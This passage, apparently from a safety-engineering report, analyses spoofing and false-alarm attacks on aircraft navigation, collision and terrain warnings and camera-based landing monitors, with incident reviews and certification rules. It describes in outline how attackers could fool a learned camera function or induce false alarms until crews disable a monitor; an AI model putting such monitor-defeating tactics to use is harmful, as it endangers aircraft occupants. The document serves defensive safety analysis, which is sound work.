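In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) measured how long 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna took to respond to falsified speeds, distances and headings, with no alarm. The students took 47 seconds on average, and all of them first assumed that an instrument had failed. Beginners took 52 seconds and the most advanced group took 42, but the effect of experience is uncertain because the statistical threshold quoted for this difference does not fit three groups totalling 30 pilots. An airliner on a 3° approach at 70 m/s descends about 170 m in 47 seconds, so if its position became false at a height of 150 m, a crew that took that long to notice would reach the ground first.

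The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (2023) describes a more realistic trial by French and Israeli authorities and a cargo airline. Eight two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 training simulator from Lyon to Bergamo, believing it was a normal training session. In one of five attacks, the satellite position drifted by about 100 m a minute during the approach, until the navigation system reported that it could no longer meet the required accuracy. On the next approach, a false terrain alert sounded with the runway in view, like those airline crews now get near GPS interference.

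All eight crews handled both events correctly, and the authorities judged that safety was never compromised. No crew understood that it was under attack, although half had just been given reading material on cyber threats. They didn't need to know, because they had an alarm to alert them and a procedure to follow. They did much worse when the fuel gauge readings slowly rose by 400 kg for each wing tank. With no alarm or procedure for this, crews generally failed to identify the problem.

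These studies support, with some confidence, the inference that crews cope well when a learned camera function disconnects clearly and they have a written procedure to follow, whatever the cause, but less well when it keeps supplying a believable wrong position. Pilots are therefore a poor substitute for a monitor that can detect such an error.

These differences could make an attack on a camera-based system easier or harder for pilots to handle. A painted pattern that fools a network may look absurd to a pilot, who would then have a better way to catch the error than the pilots who followed the false glideslope in cloud. But those pilots had other guidance to choose from after going around. Eight used the same landing system without its glideslope, nine used satellite guidance, six landed by eye, two asked the controller for radar guidance and one used a radio beacon. Pilots who rely on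 cameras because a small airport has no transmitters would have fewer choices.

### What a go-around costs

A go-around in a Boeing 737-800 uses 127 kg more fuel than a landing, according to figures that Smith and colleagues take from Boeing, and the second approach uses another 230 kg. For the larger 777-200, the figures are 399 kg and 850 kg. At January 2019 prices, the extra fuel for the 737 cost a little over $200. A diversion costs £10,000 to £80,000, according to a UK Civil Aviation Authority estimate.

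The crew also has to add power, climb, retract the flaps and landing gear, follow a new route and talk to the controller, in a short time and close to the ground. Other aircraft may be near that route. Several pilots in the terrain-warning test worried about climbing steeply at high power into nearby traffic.

The most widely quoted measure of the danger comes from the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, and its partners. FlightGlobal reports their finding that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel. Such outcomes are far less serious than an accident. Go-arounds occur on one to three flights in every 1,000. Aviation Week's *Checklist* gives the figure as one in ten *go-arounds*, but the true share would be lower if crews are more likely to report go-arounds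 that went badly.

Even so, the figures show why go-arounds work best when they are rare. At the normal rate, and taking the one-in-ten figure at face value, an airport with 100 landings a day would have one potentially hazardous go-around every 33 to 100 days. If an attack made every aircraft go around once, the airport would have about ten potentially hazardous go-arounds in a day.

Airports also have room for each go-around because go-arounds are rare. Suppose a runway receives 30 arrivals an hour, the most it can handle, and an aircraft needs 15 minutes to come round again. If every aircraft goes around once, then after the first 15 minutes 60 aircraft an hour are trying to land. Controllers would have to hold aircraft in the air or send them elsewhere. They would also notice the pattern, and Smith and colleagues expect that they would soon tell crews to stop using the falsified landing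 system. That would end the go-arounds, but the attacker would still have taken the system out of use.

Pilots seldom fly go-arounds, so they get little practice at them outside the simulator. Aviation Week also reports the Foundation's finding that procedures and training do not adequately cover many of the challenges in a go-around.

### Three false alarms in a row

The following calculation is an illustration, with invented rates. Suppose that a camera monitor falsely ends one approach in 1,000. If false alarms are independent, the probability of three in a row is

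(1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000,

or one in a billion. A designer might conclude that an aircraft will practically always land by its third attempt.

Now suppose someone has placed a pattern beside the runway that always trips the monitor. The pattern is still there when the aircraft returns, so after the first alarm the second and third are nearly certain. If such an attack occurs on one approach in 100,000, the probability of three alarms in a row is also about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the probability of three independent false alarms, even though the attack is a hundred times rarer than a chance false alarm.

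The same numbers show how much a repeated alarm reveals:

| False alarms in a row | Probability that an attack is the cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 99.99% |

A crew can reasonably try the same approach again after one alarm, but after two, a lasting cause is much more likely than bad luck, and a third identical attempt will probably fail too. The crew should then use another source of guidance, another runway or another airport, whether the cause is the attacker's pattern, low sun or a wet runway. Most of the pilots who faced the false glideslope made such a change after a single go-around.

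Published requirements for automatic landing are much stricter than the camera monitor's rate of one false alarm in 1,000 approaches. The Philippine aviation authority, CAAP (2023), requires the transmitters of an instrument landing system to reach at least "Level 3" in integrity and continuity if they serve landings in the poorest visibility. Under the international definition, a Level 3 transmitter may have at most a two-in-a-million chance of an unexpected loss of signal in any 15 seconds, which is one loss in 125,000 approaches over the last minute. If all the camera monitor's false alarms fell in that minute, it would interrupt landings 125 times as often as one such transmitter is allowed to. It would also increase the present go-around rate by between a third and 100%.

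Landing requirements also use the figure of one in a billion, but for a different risk. The *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, on landing with satellite positions corrected by a ground station, sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per landing for integrity risk, the risk of wrong guidance without a warning. It handles loss of continuity separately. A one-in-a-billion chance of three false alarms therefore does not show whether the monitor meets an integrity target. The report's calculation assumes that the causes of wrong guidance are independent, and leaves later work to confirm this.

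These continuity figures cover equipment failures. Smith and colleagues point out that an instrument landing system checks its own signal for errors but does not check for a rival signal from an attacker. A transmitter could therefore meet Level 3 throughout an attack that stopped every landing.

### Fuel, weather and repeated attempts

Someone defending a sensitive monitor could reply that none of this matters much, because a go-around is a safe manoeuvre that every pilot trains for. There is good support for this in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) on automatic landing systems that disconnect when they fail. If the autopilot is lost below the decision height, where the crew must commit to landing or go around, a manual go-around should be safe from any point down to touchdown and should not require exceptional skill, alertness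 or strength.

Pilots also go around too rarely. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, failure to go around is the biggest risk factor in approach and landing accidents, and crews break off only about 3% of the unstable approaches that they should under policy. With enough fuel and reasonable weather, an unnecessary go-around after a single false alarm is therefore a minor inconvenience compared with landing in the wrong place.

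The reply is weaker when fuel is short. On 3 October 2025, a Ryanair 737-800 flying from Pisa to Prestwick met Storm Amy and landed with about 220 kg of fuel, AVweb (2025) reports. Travel Extra's *Investigation into how Ryanair flight FR3418 landed during Storm Amy* describes two go-arounds at Prestwick and one at Edinburgh before the crew reached Manchester with fuel for another five or six minutes. EU rules require enough fuel at landing for at least 30 more minutes, according to AvGeekery. Another go-around and approach would have needed 357 kg by the Boeing figures above, more than the aircraft had.

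Nobody attacked that flight, and every go-around may have been the right decision. It shows how quickly fuel reserves can run down when landing attempts fail for the same reason, in this case a storm that covered both Scottish airports. A pattern painted at one runway would not affect a landing at another, so diverting early is a better defence against that kind of attack than against a storm. But if a monitor had falsely rejected the landing at Manchester, the crew might have been unable to comply safely.

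In the French and Israeli trial, one attack made the fuel gauges show 800 kg more than the aircraft had, which would be enough for two more go-arounds and approaches in a 737. The trial's designers considered this the least likely of their attacks, but they also considered combining it with others. A crew that had just diverted might then count on fuel it didn't have.

Weather affects the crew's judgement as well as its fuel. Five of the ten pilots who landed despite the first terrain warning said they could do so because visibility was good. In fog they would probably have gone around, so bad weather makes it easier to force a go-around. It also makes recovery harder, because the crew has less evidence on the next approach that the alarm was false.

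Always going around at an alarm is thus safe on the first attempt but increasingly risky after that. How strict the monitor should be also depends on the remaining fuel. It can be strict when there is plenty, because a false alarm then does little harm. If only enough fuel remains for one approach, the crew has to weigh the chance that the monitor is right against the near certainty of running out if they go around. That decision requires more information than the monitor's camera data.

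### With no pilot on board

An aircraft without a pilot would have nobody on board to be startled by a false alarm or to switch off the monitor out of annoyance, and an attacker could not use repeated false alarms to make it ignore a real one. But the pilots in these studies looked at the runway, decided that some warnings were false, worked out which guidance had failed and found another way to land. An automatic system will do these things only if its designers have provided for them.

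Faced with a false terrain warning, 20 pilots went around on their first approach, and 19 of them overruled the alarm and landed on the second. An uncrewed aircraft that followed the initial procedure every time would have kept going around until it diverted or ran out of fuel. A designer could let the software overrule a monitor after repeated alarms, but an attacker could then trigger false alarms until the software ignored the monitor, before introducing a dangerous error.

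A better rule would keep the monitor's rejections binding but, after two of them, have the aircraft switch to guidance that does not depend on the camera or divert to another airport while it still had enough fuel. This requires either backup guidance accurate enough for landing or a second airport that the same attack cannot reach. It also requires enough reserve fuel for several consecutive rejections, because the one-in-a-billion calculation does not apply.

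The last few seconds before touchdown are the hardest part. For landings in very poor visibility, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* explains that the visibility limit allows the pilot to land by hand if the guidance fails below the decision height. An aircraft with nobody on board lacks that fallback, so it would need either an automatic go-around that works all the way to touchdown or landing guidance that keeps working after a failure.

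A remote pilot could supply some of the missing judgement. The students in the Cessna simulator needed 47 seconds to respond from inside the cockpit, and a remote pilot would also have to understand the situation over a radio link. A response after that long may be soon enough to choose another airport after a go-around, but it is too late to save a landing that goes wrong at 150 m. As in the taxiing case, the remote pilot may also have only the aircraft's own camera to rely on.

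## False collision and terrain warnings in airline service

Airline crews have received false collision and terrain warnings in flight as well as in the simulator. In March 2025, crews landing at Washington received instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, to avoid aircraft that did not exist. Since 2023, false satellite signals have repeatedly set off terrain warnings on flights near war zones.

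Neither warning system uses machine learning, but both work much like run-time assurance. A certified monitor tracks the aircraft while the crew and autopilot fly it, and issues an instruction to take evasive action if it predicts a collision. The pilots switch to the evasive manoeuvre themselves, so they can also refuse the instruction or turn the monitor off.

### The signals behind each warning

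The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries nearby aircraft by radio, without help from controllers on the ground, and their transponders reply automatically. As Longo, Ratto and colleagues explain in *Unknown Target* (2026), TCAS calculates another aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and reads its altitude from the reply. It also estimates the aircraft's direction, but this estimate can be wrong by up to 27 degrees.

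In simplified form, TCAS divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to get the time until they meet. An aircraft 3 km away and closing at 150 m/s is 20 seconds away. If the time is short and the altitudes are too close, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*, which only warns the crew, or a *resolution advisory*, which is an instruction to make a vertical manoeuvre such as a climb or descent. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to select compatible manoeuvres. If the other aircraft has only an older type of transponder, TCAS selects a manoeuvre without this coordination.

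These answers are not encrypted, and they carry no authentication that would let the receiver check that an aircraft sent them.

A terrain-warning system has two parts, which depend on different signals. The basic part measures height above the ground with the radio altimeter, the instrument whose signals were falsified in the simulator study. The look-ahead part compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns of high ground ahead. FAA slides confirm that this part depends on satellite positioning. It resembles the F-16's Auto GCAS, except that the pilots must fly the pull-up themselves.

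As with Auto GCAS, a false position near high ground can trigger a needless pull-up. A false altitude can also explain a warning at 11,000 m, which a false position cannot, because that is higher than any mountain. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* lists altitude among the data that are typically wrong after an aircraft's receiver accepts a false signal.

### Phantom traffic near Washington

For three hours on the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport along the Potomac River reported collision alerts but could see no other aircraft. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people, so the crews had good reason to take the alerts seriously.

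Published counts differ slightly. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least a dozen affected flights. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reported ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds, citing an FAA briefing. Longo and colleagues identified ten affected airliners from radio recordings and the aircraft's own broadcasts. Eight received resolution advisories, two received only traffic advisories, and three of the ten went around. The FAA's count of resolution advisories may be higher because it includes Coast Guard aircraft and covers the first week of March.

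The phantom appeared to be above the arriving aircraft, so TCAS ordered them to descend when they were already at about 1,200 feet. "We had to dive a little bit," one pilot said. Tower controllers told crews they knew of no traffic there, but a controller cannot cancel a resolution advisory.

The pilots in the simulator study learned to distrust repeated false orders, but this gave little protection at Washington because the alerts kept reaching new crews. A false alarm that each crew obeys only once or twice can therefore disrupt an airport for a whole morning. Controllers can warn later crews, and the tower told at least one about an earlier alert, but a crew must still obey the next order to descend.

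### Counter-drone equipment as the cause

Officials blamed counter-drone equipment for the false TCAS alerts. Senator Ted Cruz said the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing such equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning not to (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service denied testing anything on the day of the alerts, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

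According to the House letter, an FAA analysis of radio signals traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a specific frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies. The FAA concluded that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside those limits and had not given notice of switching it on. The letter's signatories still asked whether this had been a test or a response to a real drone. Almost a year later, Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, again gave testing as the cause, citing the FAA and Cruz.

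None of these official accounts reports hostile intent. Cruz said the agencies had caused the alerts "inadvertently".

Longo and colleagues disagree with the official explanation, calling the events "consistent with a deliberate cyberattack". They make a good case that a transmitter on the ground was sending signals that TCAS accepted as replies from an aircraft. The eight aircraft broadcast 110 messages about their alerts, and 106 put the phantom aircraft at the same altitude, 2,300 feet on the standard pressure scale. Controllers never reported seeing the phantom on radar. Stray noise from badly filtered equipment seems unlikely to produce such a steady altitude, so the official explanation does not fully explain the mechanism.

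But this evidence is little help in judging intent. The researchers estimate that the transmitter was about 900 m from the centre of a small prohibited zone over the US Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives. That fits the official account well. They suggest that a counter-drone system might deliberately create phantom traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. They add, only as an illustration, that a foreign state could choose such a site to throw suspicion on the US government. There was probably no attacker, but the alerts had the same effect as a forced intervention.

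The researchers also propose a faster way to find such a transmitter, using the directions and distances that aircraft broadcast during an alert. In the Washington data, two aircraft with alerts less than 40 minutes apart were enough to narrow the source to 4.3 km². However, this area is a 33% confidence region, so the source would lie outside it about two times in three. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% region would cover about 32 km².

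### The laboratory work and the US advisory

Researchers had shown before the Washington alerts that false aircraft could trigger TCAS. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by radio on a certified aircraft test system, whereas earlier attempts by others had worked only in simulation. The test took place under controlled conditions, so it did not establish how reliably an attacker could do the same to aircraft in flight.

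The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded with an advisory in January 2025. According to Longo and colleagues, the agency acknowledged the weakness but considered it difficult to exploit outside a laboratory and unlikely to matter in practice. It also said no mitigation was available against false aircraft.

The Washington alerts weaken the agency's reassurance because a transmitter outside any laboratory affected at least eight airliners, whether or not its operator meant it to. The 2026 paper weakens it less, because its experiments took place in a shielded enclosure at very low power, since transmitting such signals in the open is illegal. The experiments support the proposed explanation for the Washington alerts, but they don't show how easily someone could cause such alerts again.

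A lasting fix is difficult because equipment on old and new aircraft has to work together. Even if new transponders authenticated their replies, TCAS would still have to accept unauthenticated replies from older aircraft, and an attacker could imitate those. Ignoring older transponders would have prevented the Washington alerts, but TCAS would then miss real aircraft that carry them. Requiring confirmation from ground radar would also have helped, but a last-resort system would then depend on the ground control it is meant to back up.

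Locating the transmitter does not prevent the first alerts, though it could shorten an attack. The proposed method also has a gap when the intruder appears to have a newer transponder, because the aircraft's broadcast then gives only the intruder's identity, not its distance or direction. Longo and colleagues suggest adding both to the broadcast, and sending it for traffic advisories too. Until those changes are made, controllers would have to ask pilots to read the distance and direction from their displays.

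### Terrain warnings from false satellite positions

False terrain warnings affect a much wider area. In 2024, OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, brought together 950 pilots, controllers and engineers to study falsified satellite signals. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) found that states transmit nearly all of these signals, because of regional conflicts, and that nobody had directly targeted a civil aircraft. The CNN reporter Katie Hunt writes in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) that the usual targets are drones and missiles. The terrain warnings are therefore a side effect of signals deliberately falsified to mislead other targets.

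OPSGROUP found that terrain-warning systems that had received false signals still did not work correctly once the true signals returned. In many reports, the warnings continued from cruise to landing. According to the RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025), a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv had a false "pull up" warning in July 2025 after both its GPS receivers failed, and it then stayed on the ground for a week.

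The newest figures are for interference with satellite navigation, not terrain warnings. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives the rate at which aircraft lost GPS. Hunt gives an interference-tracking company's estimate for spring 2026 and the number of reports Finland's transport agency received.

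| What the figure counts | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights with falsified positions | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | 41,000 | OPSGROUP |
| Terrain warnings reported at one control centre | January to July 2024 | 36 | OPSGROUP |
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 2024 | 56.1 | IATA |
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 | IATA |
| Flights affected by interference | Spring 2026 | about 900 a day | Hunt |
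| Interference reports in Finland | 2025 | 1,704 | Hunt |
| Interference reports in Finland | January and February 2026 | 421 | Hunt |

The rate of GPS loss doubled from 2021 to 2025 but had almost stopped rising by then. Finland received about 210 reports a month in early 2026, up from an average of 142 in 2025, though two winter months may not represent the year. A Honeywell manager quoted by Aviation Week said EASA had received 6,000 reports of falsified signals in one year, a quarter of them from aircraft on approach, and the true number was probably 50 times higher. That would be about 820 a day, close to the estimate of 900.

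The 36 terrain warnings came from 2,021 interference reports, or 1.8%. At that rate, 900 flights a day would have about 16 false terrain warnings. The true number is probably higher, because controllers may not hear of a warning if the crew stays on course. IATA has only proposed a systematic analysis of terrain warnings linked to interference. An EASA page with data up to November 2026 still lists false terrain warnings among the common symptoms of falsified signals.

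### Obeying a false "pull up"

A crew that follows a false terrain warning climbs suddenly, which neither the controller nor the crews of aircraft above expect. The control centre in the table recorded eight such climbs in seven months, all linked to falsified satellite signals. TCAS withholds its resolution advisories while a crew is responding to a terrain warning, because an order to descend towards real terrain could be fatal. When the warning is false, the aircraft therefore climbs towards other traffic with part of its collision protection suspended.

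The risk of responding to a false warning also depends on altitude. Pilots train for go-arounds close to the runway, but false warnings have caused go-arounds at around 4,000 feet, where the procedure is less familiar. At cruising altitude, an airliner has little margin above its stall speed, and OPSGROUP received reports of speed falling rapidly towards a stall after pilots pulled up.

GPS interference can do more harm than causing an extra go-around, because breaking off a landing is safe only if the air outside the airport is safe. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny and reported "pull up" warnings. Fog made it difficult to land using radio beacons, and the crew turned back after two failed attempts. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president said in 2025 that Russian missiles,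 fired at a drone, had exploded near the aircraft. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, told CNN that without the interference the aircraft would very likely have landed an hour earlier, though this cannot be tested.

Airlines have responded partly by relying less on satellite navigation. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids. The international pilots' federation recommends resetting aircraft systems on the ground after any flight with suspected interference. EASA (2026) has added standard wording for pilots and controllers to its safety bulletin on interference, which should make it easier to explain a sudden climb.

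### Switching the warning off

According to the FAA slides, a pilot can either ignore the alert or fly the mandatory manoeuvre. The alert may repeat, and the pilot cannot turn down the sound.

Many crews therefore inhibit the look-ahead part. If the operator has an approved procedure, OPSGROUP recommends doing this to prevent false alerts at cruising altitude. A commercial pilot told CNN that crews sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch to silence the alarms.

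Inhibiting the look-ahead part can be the right decision. When it has a false position, neither a warning nor the absence of one is useful. At cruising altitude there is no terrain to hit, and the basic part can still warn of the ground later because it uses the radio altimeter. Inhibiting only the part with bad data is much better than disabling the whole system.

Crews may struggle to know when to switch the look-ahead part back on, because a GPS receiver can look normal after the interference ends but still hold false data. If they restore it for landing, they may get another false warning, or no warning when they need one. OPSGROUP also found that many pilots wrongly believed they could protect the terrain system by disconnecting GPS from the navigation computer. The terrain system can keep using the false GPS position after that.

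Crews may also begin to doubt the basic part, although it was never affected. OPSGROUP warns that they may take its genuine alerts less seriously, and that they already react more slowly because false warnings are so common. According to the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the FAA's guide for pilots lists mistrust and delayed or inaccurate responses among the possible effects. CNN reports that the FAA guide also says lost trust can be hard to regain.

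So far the evidence for this loss of trust is mainly crew reports and expert opinion. About 70% of the 1,997 people who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their safety concern as very high or extreme, but the most worried pilots may have been the most likely to answer. Pilots also react slowly for reasons other than false satellite signals. A safety specialist at NBAA, the US business aviation association, said that pilots generally respond poorly to terrain warnings. Some seem to doubt the warning, while others think they have more time than they do. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes pilots who inhibit the system because it keeps sounding when they deliberately fly low. Nuisance alarms alone can therefore lead pilots to disable a monitor, even without a false signal.

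### The errors a disabled monitor lets through

Besides causing an unnecessary manoeuvre, a forced intervention can do a second harm later, if people stop trusting the monitor or switch it off. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how large this second harm can be. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous errors, and crews switch it off on 5% of flights. It then misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%

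of dangerous errors, about six times as many as before. Improving the monitor so that it catches 99.9% would only reduce this to 5.1%. Once people start disabling a monitor, reducing false alarms may do more for safety than improving detection.

The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that crews disable the monitor on random flights. They disable it where satellite positions are false, and on those flights the aircraft's navigation is also more likely to be wrong. OPSGROUP received several reports of crews who nearly landed on the wrong parallel runway because false signals had shifted their map. The terrain system is not designed to catch that mistake, but its look-ahead function is meant to guard against the same shift near mountains. It cannot do so while it has the same false position or is switched off.

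An attacker could cause false alarms first and the dangerous error later, as with software that overrules repeated alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a learned camera function by comparing the camera's runway position with a satellite position. If the satellite position is false, the monitor rejects a camera that is working correctly. The pilots can see that the camera is right, so they may reasonably switch off the monitor and keep using the camera. On a later approach where they can't see the runway, for instance in fog, neither the monitor nor the pilots would catch an error caused by a pattern that misleads the camera. Near a conflict zone, the attacker might not even need to cause the false alarms, because military transmitters already cause false satellite positions every day.

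Designers can prevent this by making the camera function disconnect whenever its monitor is off. F3269 likewise allows the function to operate only where a monitor works. TCAS and terrain warnings can't follow such a rule, because the crew must keep flying whether or not the monitor works. But if the camera's monitor relies on satellites, the rule would disconnect the camera function wherever satellite positions are false, which is where a landing aid that needs no satellites would be most useful.

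## Aviation rules on deliberate interference and learned functions

A manufacturer seeking approval for a camera function has to address accidents and attacks in separate processes. The safety assessment covers chance failures and mistakes, while the airworthiness-security process covers deliberate interference with the aircraft's systems. Both processes may leave out a false line painted on a runway.

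### Failures, mistakes and sabotage

In a safety assessment, engineers list the ways each function can fail and classify the worst effect of each failure. The class determines how improbable the failure must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the function. For large aeroplanes the usual values are these:

| Worst effect | Greatest probability per flight hour | Development level |
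|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |

The probabilities apply to random failures, such as a cracked solder joint, for which engineers have failure rates. A design error has no useful rate, because a mistake in the code is present from the first flight and appears whenever an input triggers it. For design errors, authorities therefore ask for a level of rigour in development instead of a probability.

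SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and its sensors as hardware that fails at random. A network's errors fit neither group well. The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at accepted error thresholds, so a network that misplaces the runway in one image out of 500 could count as correct. An attacker who can recreate such an image could cause the error more often than the accepted rate.

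European guidance on system safety, AMC 25.1309, includes runway conditions among the external events that designers must consider, but its definition of external events excludes sabotage. The safety assessment therefore covers a worn centreline but not one that somebody has deliberately altered.

### The security process and its definition

Aviation has separate standards for deliberate interference. RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, publishes DO-326A, which sets out the security process, and DO-356A, which gives methods for carrying it out. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the equivalent ED-202A and ED-203A.

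The applicant draws a boundary around the aircraft's systems and lists the routes by which an attacker could cross it. For each attack, the applicant works out the worst effect on safety, using the same classes as the safety assessment. The applicant also judges how difficult the attack would be, rather than calculating a failure rate, because attacks are not random events. If the remaining risk is too high, the applicant has to add protection and show that it works.

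The process covers *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction*. DO-326A defines this as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because someone, without authorisation, accesses, uses, discloses, denies, disrupts, modifies or destroys information or aircraft system interfaces. According to a note to the definition, this includes malware, forged data and the effects of external systems, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming.

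The following table applies that definition to attacks from earlier sections. The classifications are interpretations of the wording, and an authority could decide some cases differently.

| Deliberate act | Inside the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in the landing computer | Yes | The note names malware |
| False satellite signal | Yes | Forged data |
| Jammed satellite signal | No | The note excludes jamming |
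| False laser returns sent to a lidar | Probably | Forged data that enters through a sensor |
| Bright light shone into a camera | Probably not | It resembles jamming |
| False centreline painted on a runway | Unclear | The information is false, but the means is paint |
| Box placed beside a taxiway to stop an aircraft | Probably not | The object is real and every measurement is correct |

The definition could reasonably include the painted line, because the camera is a route by which information enters the aircraft and someone has forged that information. The effect on the guidance software is the same whether the false information comes from a transmitter or from paint. But the definition concerns *electronic* interaction, and painting a runway is a physical act on airport property. The exclusion of "physical attacks" was probably meant for damage to the aircraft, but an applicant could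 rely on it to exclude the painted line.

If neither process covers the painted line, nobody has to analyse it. An authority can close this gap by agreeing in writing, for each project, which process covers altered scenery. Including it in the security process would also raise the awkward question of how difficult such an attack is. The main obstacle to painting a runway is the airport fence, which the aircraft manufacturer doesn't control, and someone could lay a pattern on a field under the approach path without crossing the fence.

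The word "intentional" in the definition also leaves unclear whether an applicant must protect a system against interference that was not meant to affect it. The false satellite signals near war zones are deliberate but aimed at drones and missiles, and the phantom traffic at Washington was probably an accident. An applicant who protects a system against intentional forgery will usually protect it against these side effects too.

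### The FAA's security proposal

The FAA has long handled aircraft security through *special conditions*, extra requirements it writes for a particular design with a feature that the general rules do not cover. In August 2024 it proposed a general rule for transport-category aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to identify, assess and mitigate the safety risks from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. EASA has had a similar requirement for large aeroplanes since 2021.

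The FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows US security regulation. It has meanwhile kept issuing special conditions, including a set for a Honeywell modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet that took effect on 18 June. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) reports that the design must prevent "inadvertent or malicious changes" to the equipment, systems and networks needed for safe flight. A painted line would not violate that condition, because it changes none of them.

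The proposed rule does not mention learned functions, so it sets no requirements for run-time monitors, robustness to adversarial images or false-alarm rates. It could still affect a monitor indirectly. If a false signal can make the monitor disconnect the camera at a dangerous moment, the applicant would have to treat that as a security risk. A forced go-around in good weather might not count as one, because the aircraft remains safe.

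In July 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes align with all the key federal and industry practices GAO had identified for reducing cybersecurity risks to avionics. This finding supports the FAA's handling of ordinary avionics security, but it is not evidence about the security of cameras.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

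EASA has published more on machine learning than the FAA, but none of it is binding yet. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (2024), sets objectives for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA does not present it as definitive guidance, but can apply it to a particular project through a document called a certification review item. The paper's worked examples include Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system.

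Of EASA's documents, this one comes closest to run-time assurance. It calls for designers to monitor whether the network's inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for and whether its outputs stay within their expected performance. Where the other evidence leaves too much risk, it suggests monitoring the output in real time and falling back on a conventional system. This is broadly the F3269 architecture, used here as an additional layer of protection that does not replace evidence about the network itself.

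The concept paper covers attacks separately from robustness, in a section on information security where applicants are asked to identify and reduce threats specific to machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) says robustness includes resilience to small changes or noise in the input and behaviour in adverse conditions. A false centreline is neither a small change nor noise, so a network could pass a test of small changes and still follow the line.

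A mathematical version of the robustness requirement shows this more clearly. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, defines a network *N* as locally robust at an image *x*₀ if

‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *δ* implies *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀).

This means that no image within distance *δ* of the original changes the answer. Engineers like this property because tools can check it. But it covers only the chosen images and *δ*, and 20 m of fresh white paint changes far more pixels than any practical *δ* allows.

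EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

EASA wrote the first proposal in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. Article 15, in that section, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs and calls, where appropriate, for measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data. Under the Act, these requirements do not apply to aircraft directly, but aviation rules must take them into account. EASA therefore has a legal reason to address adversarial inputs, whether or not they are "electronic". Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy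 but sets no limit on a monitor's false alarms.

EASA's rulemaking task may eventually cover runways as well as aircraft. Its terms of reference list the rules on aerodromes and on organisations' information security among those EASA may amend. An airport is more likely than an aircraft designer to find and remove a false line on a runway.

EASA is at an earlier stage with functions that have little or no human involvement. On 3 June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds what it calls advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

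In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects and suggests asking applicants how they will detect cyber threats and misuse in service. The paper does not propose an acceptable false-alarm rate.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

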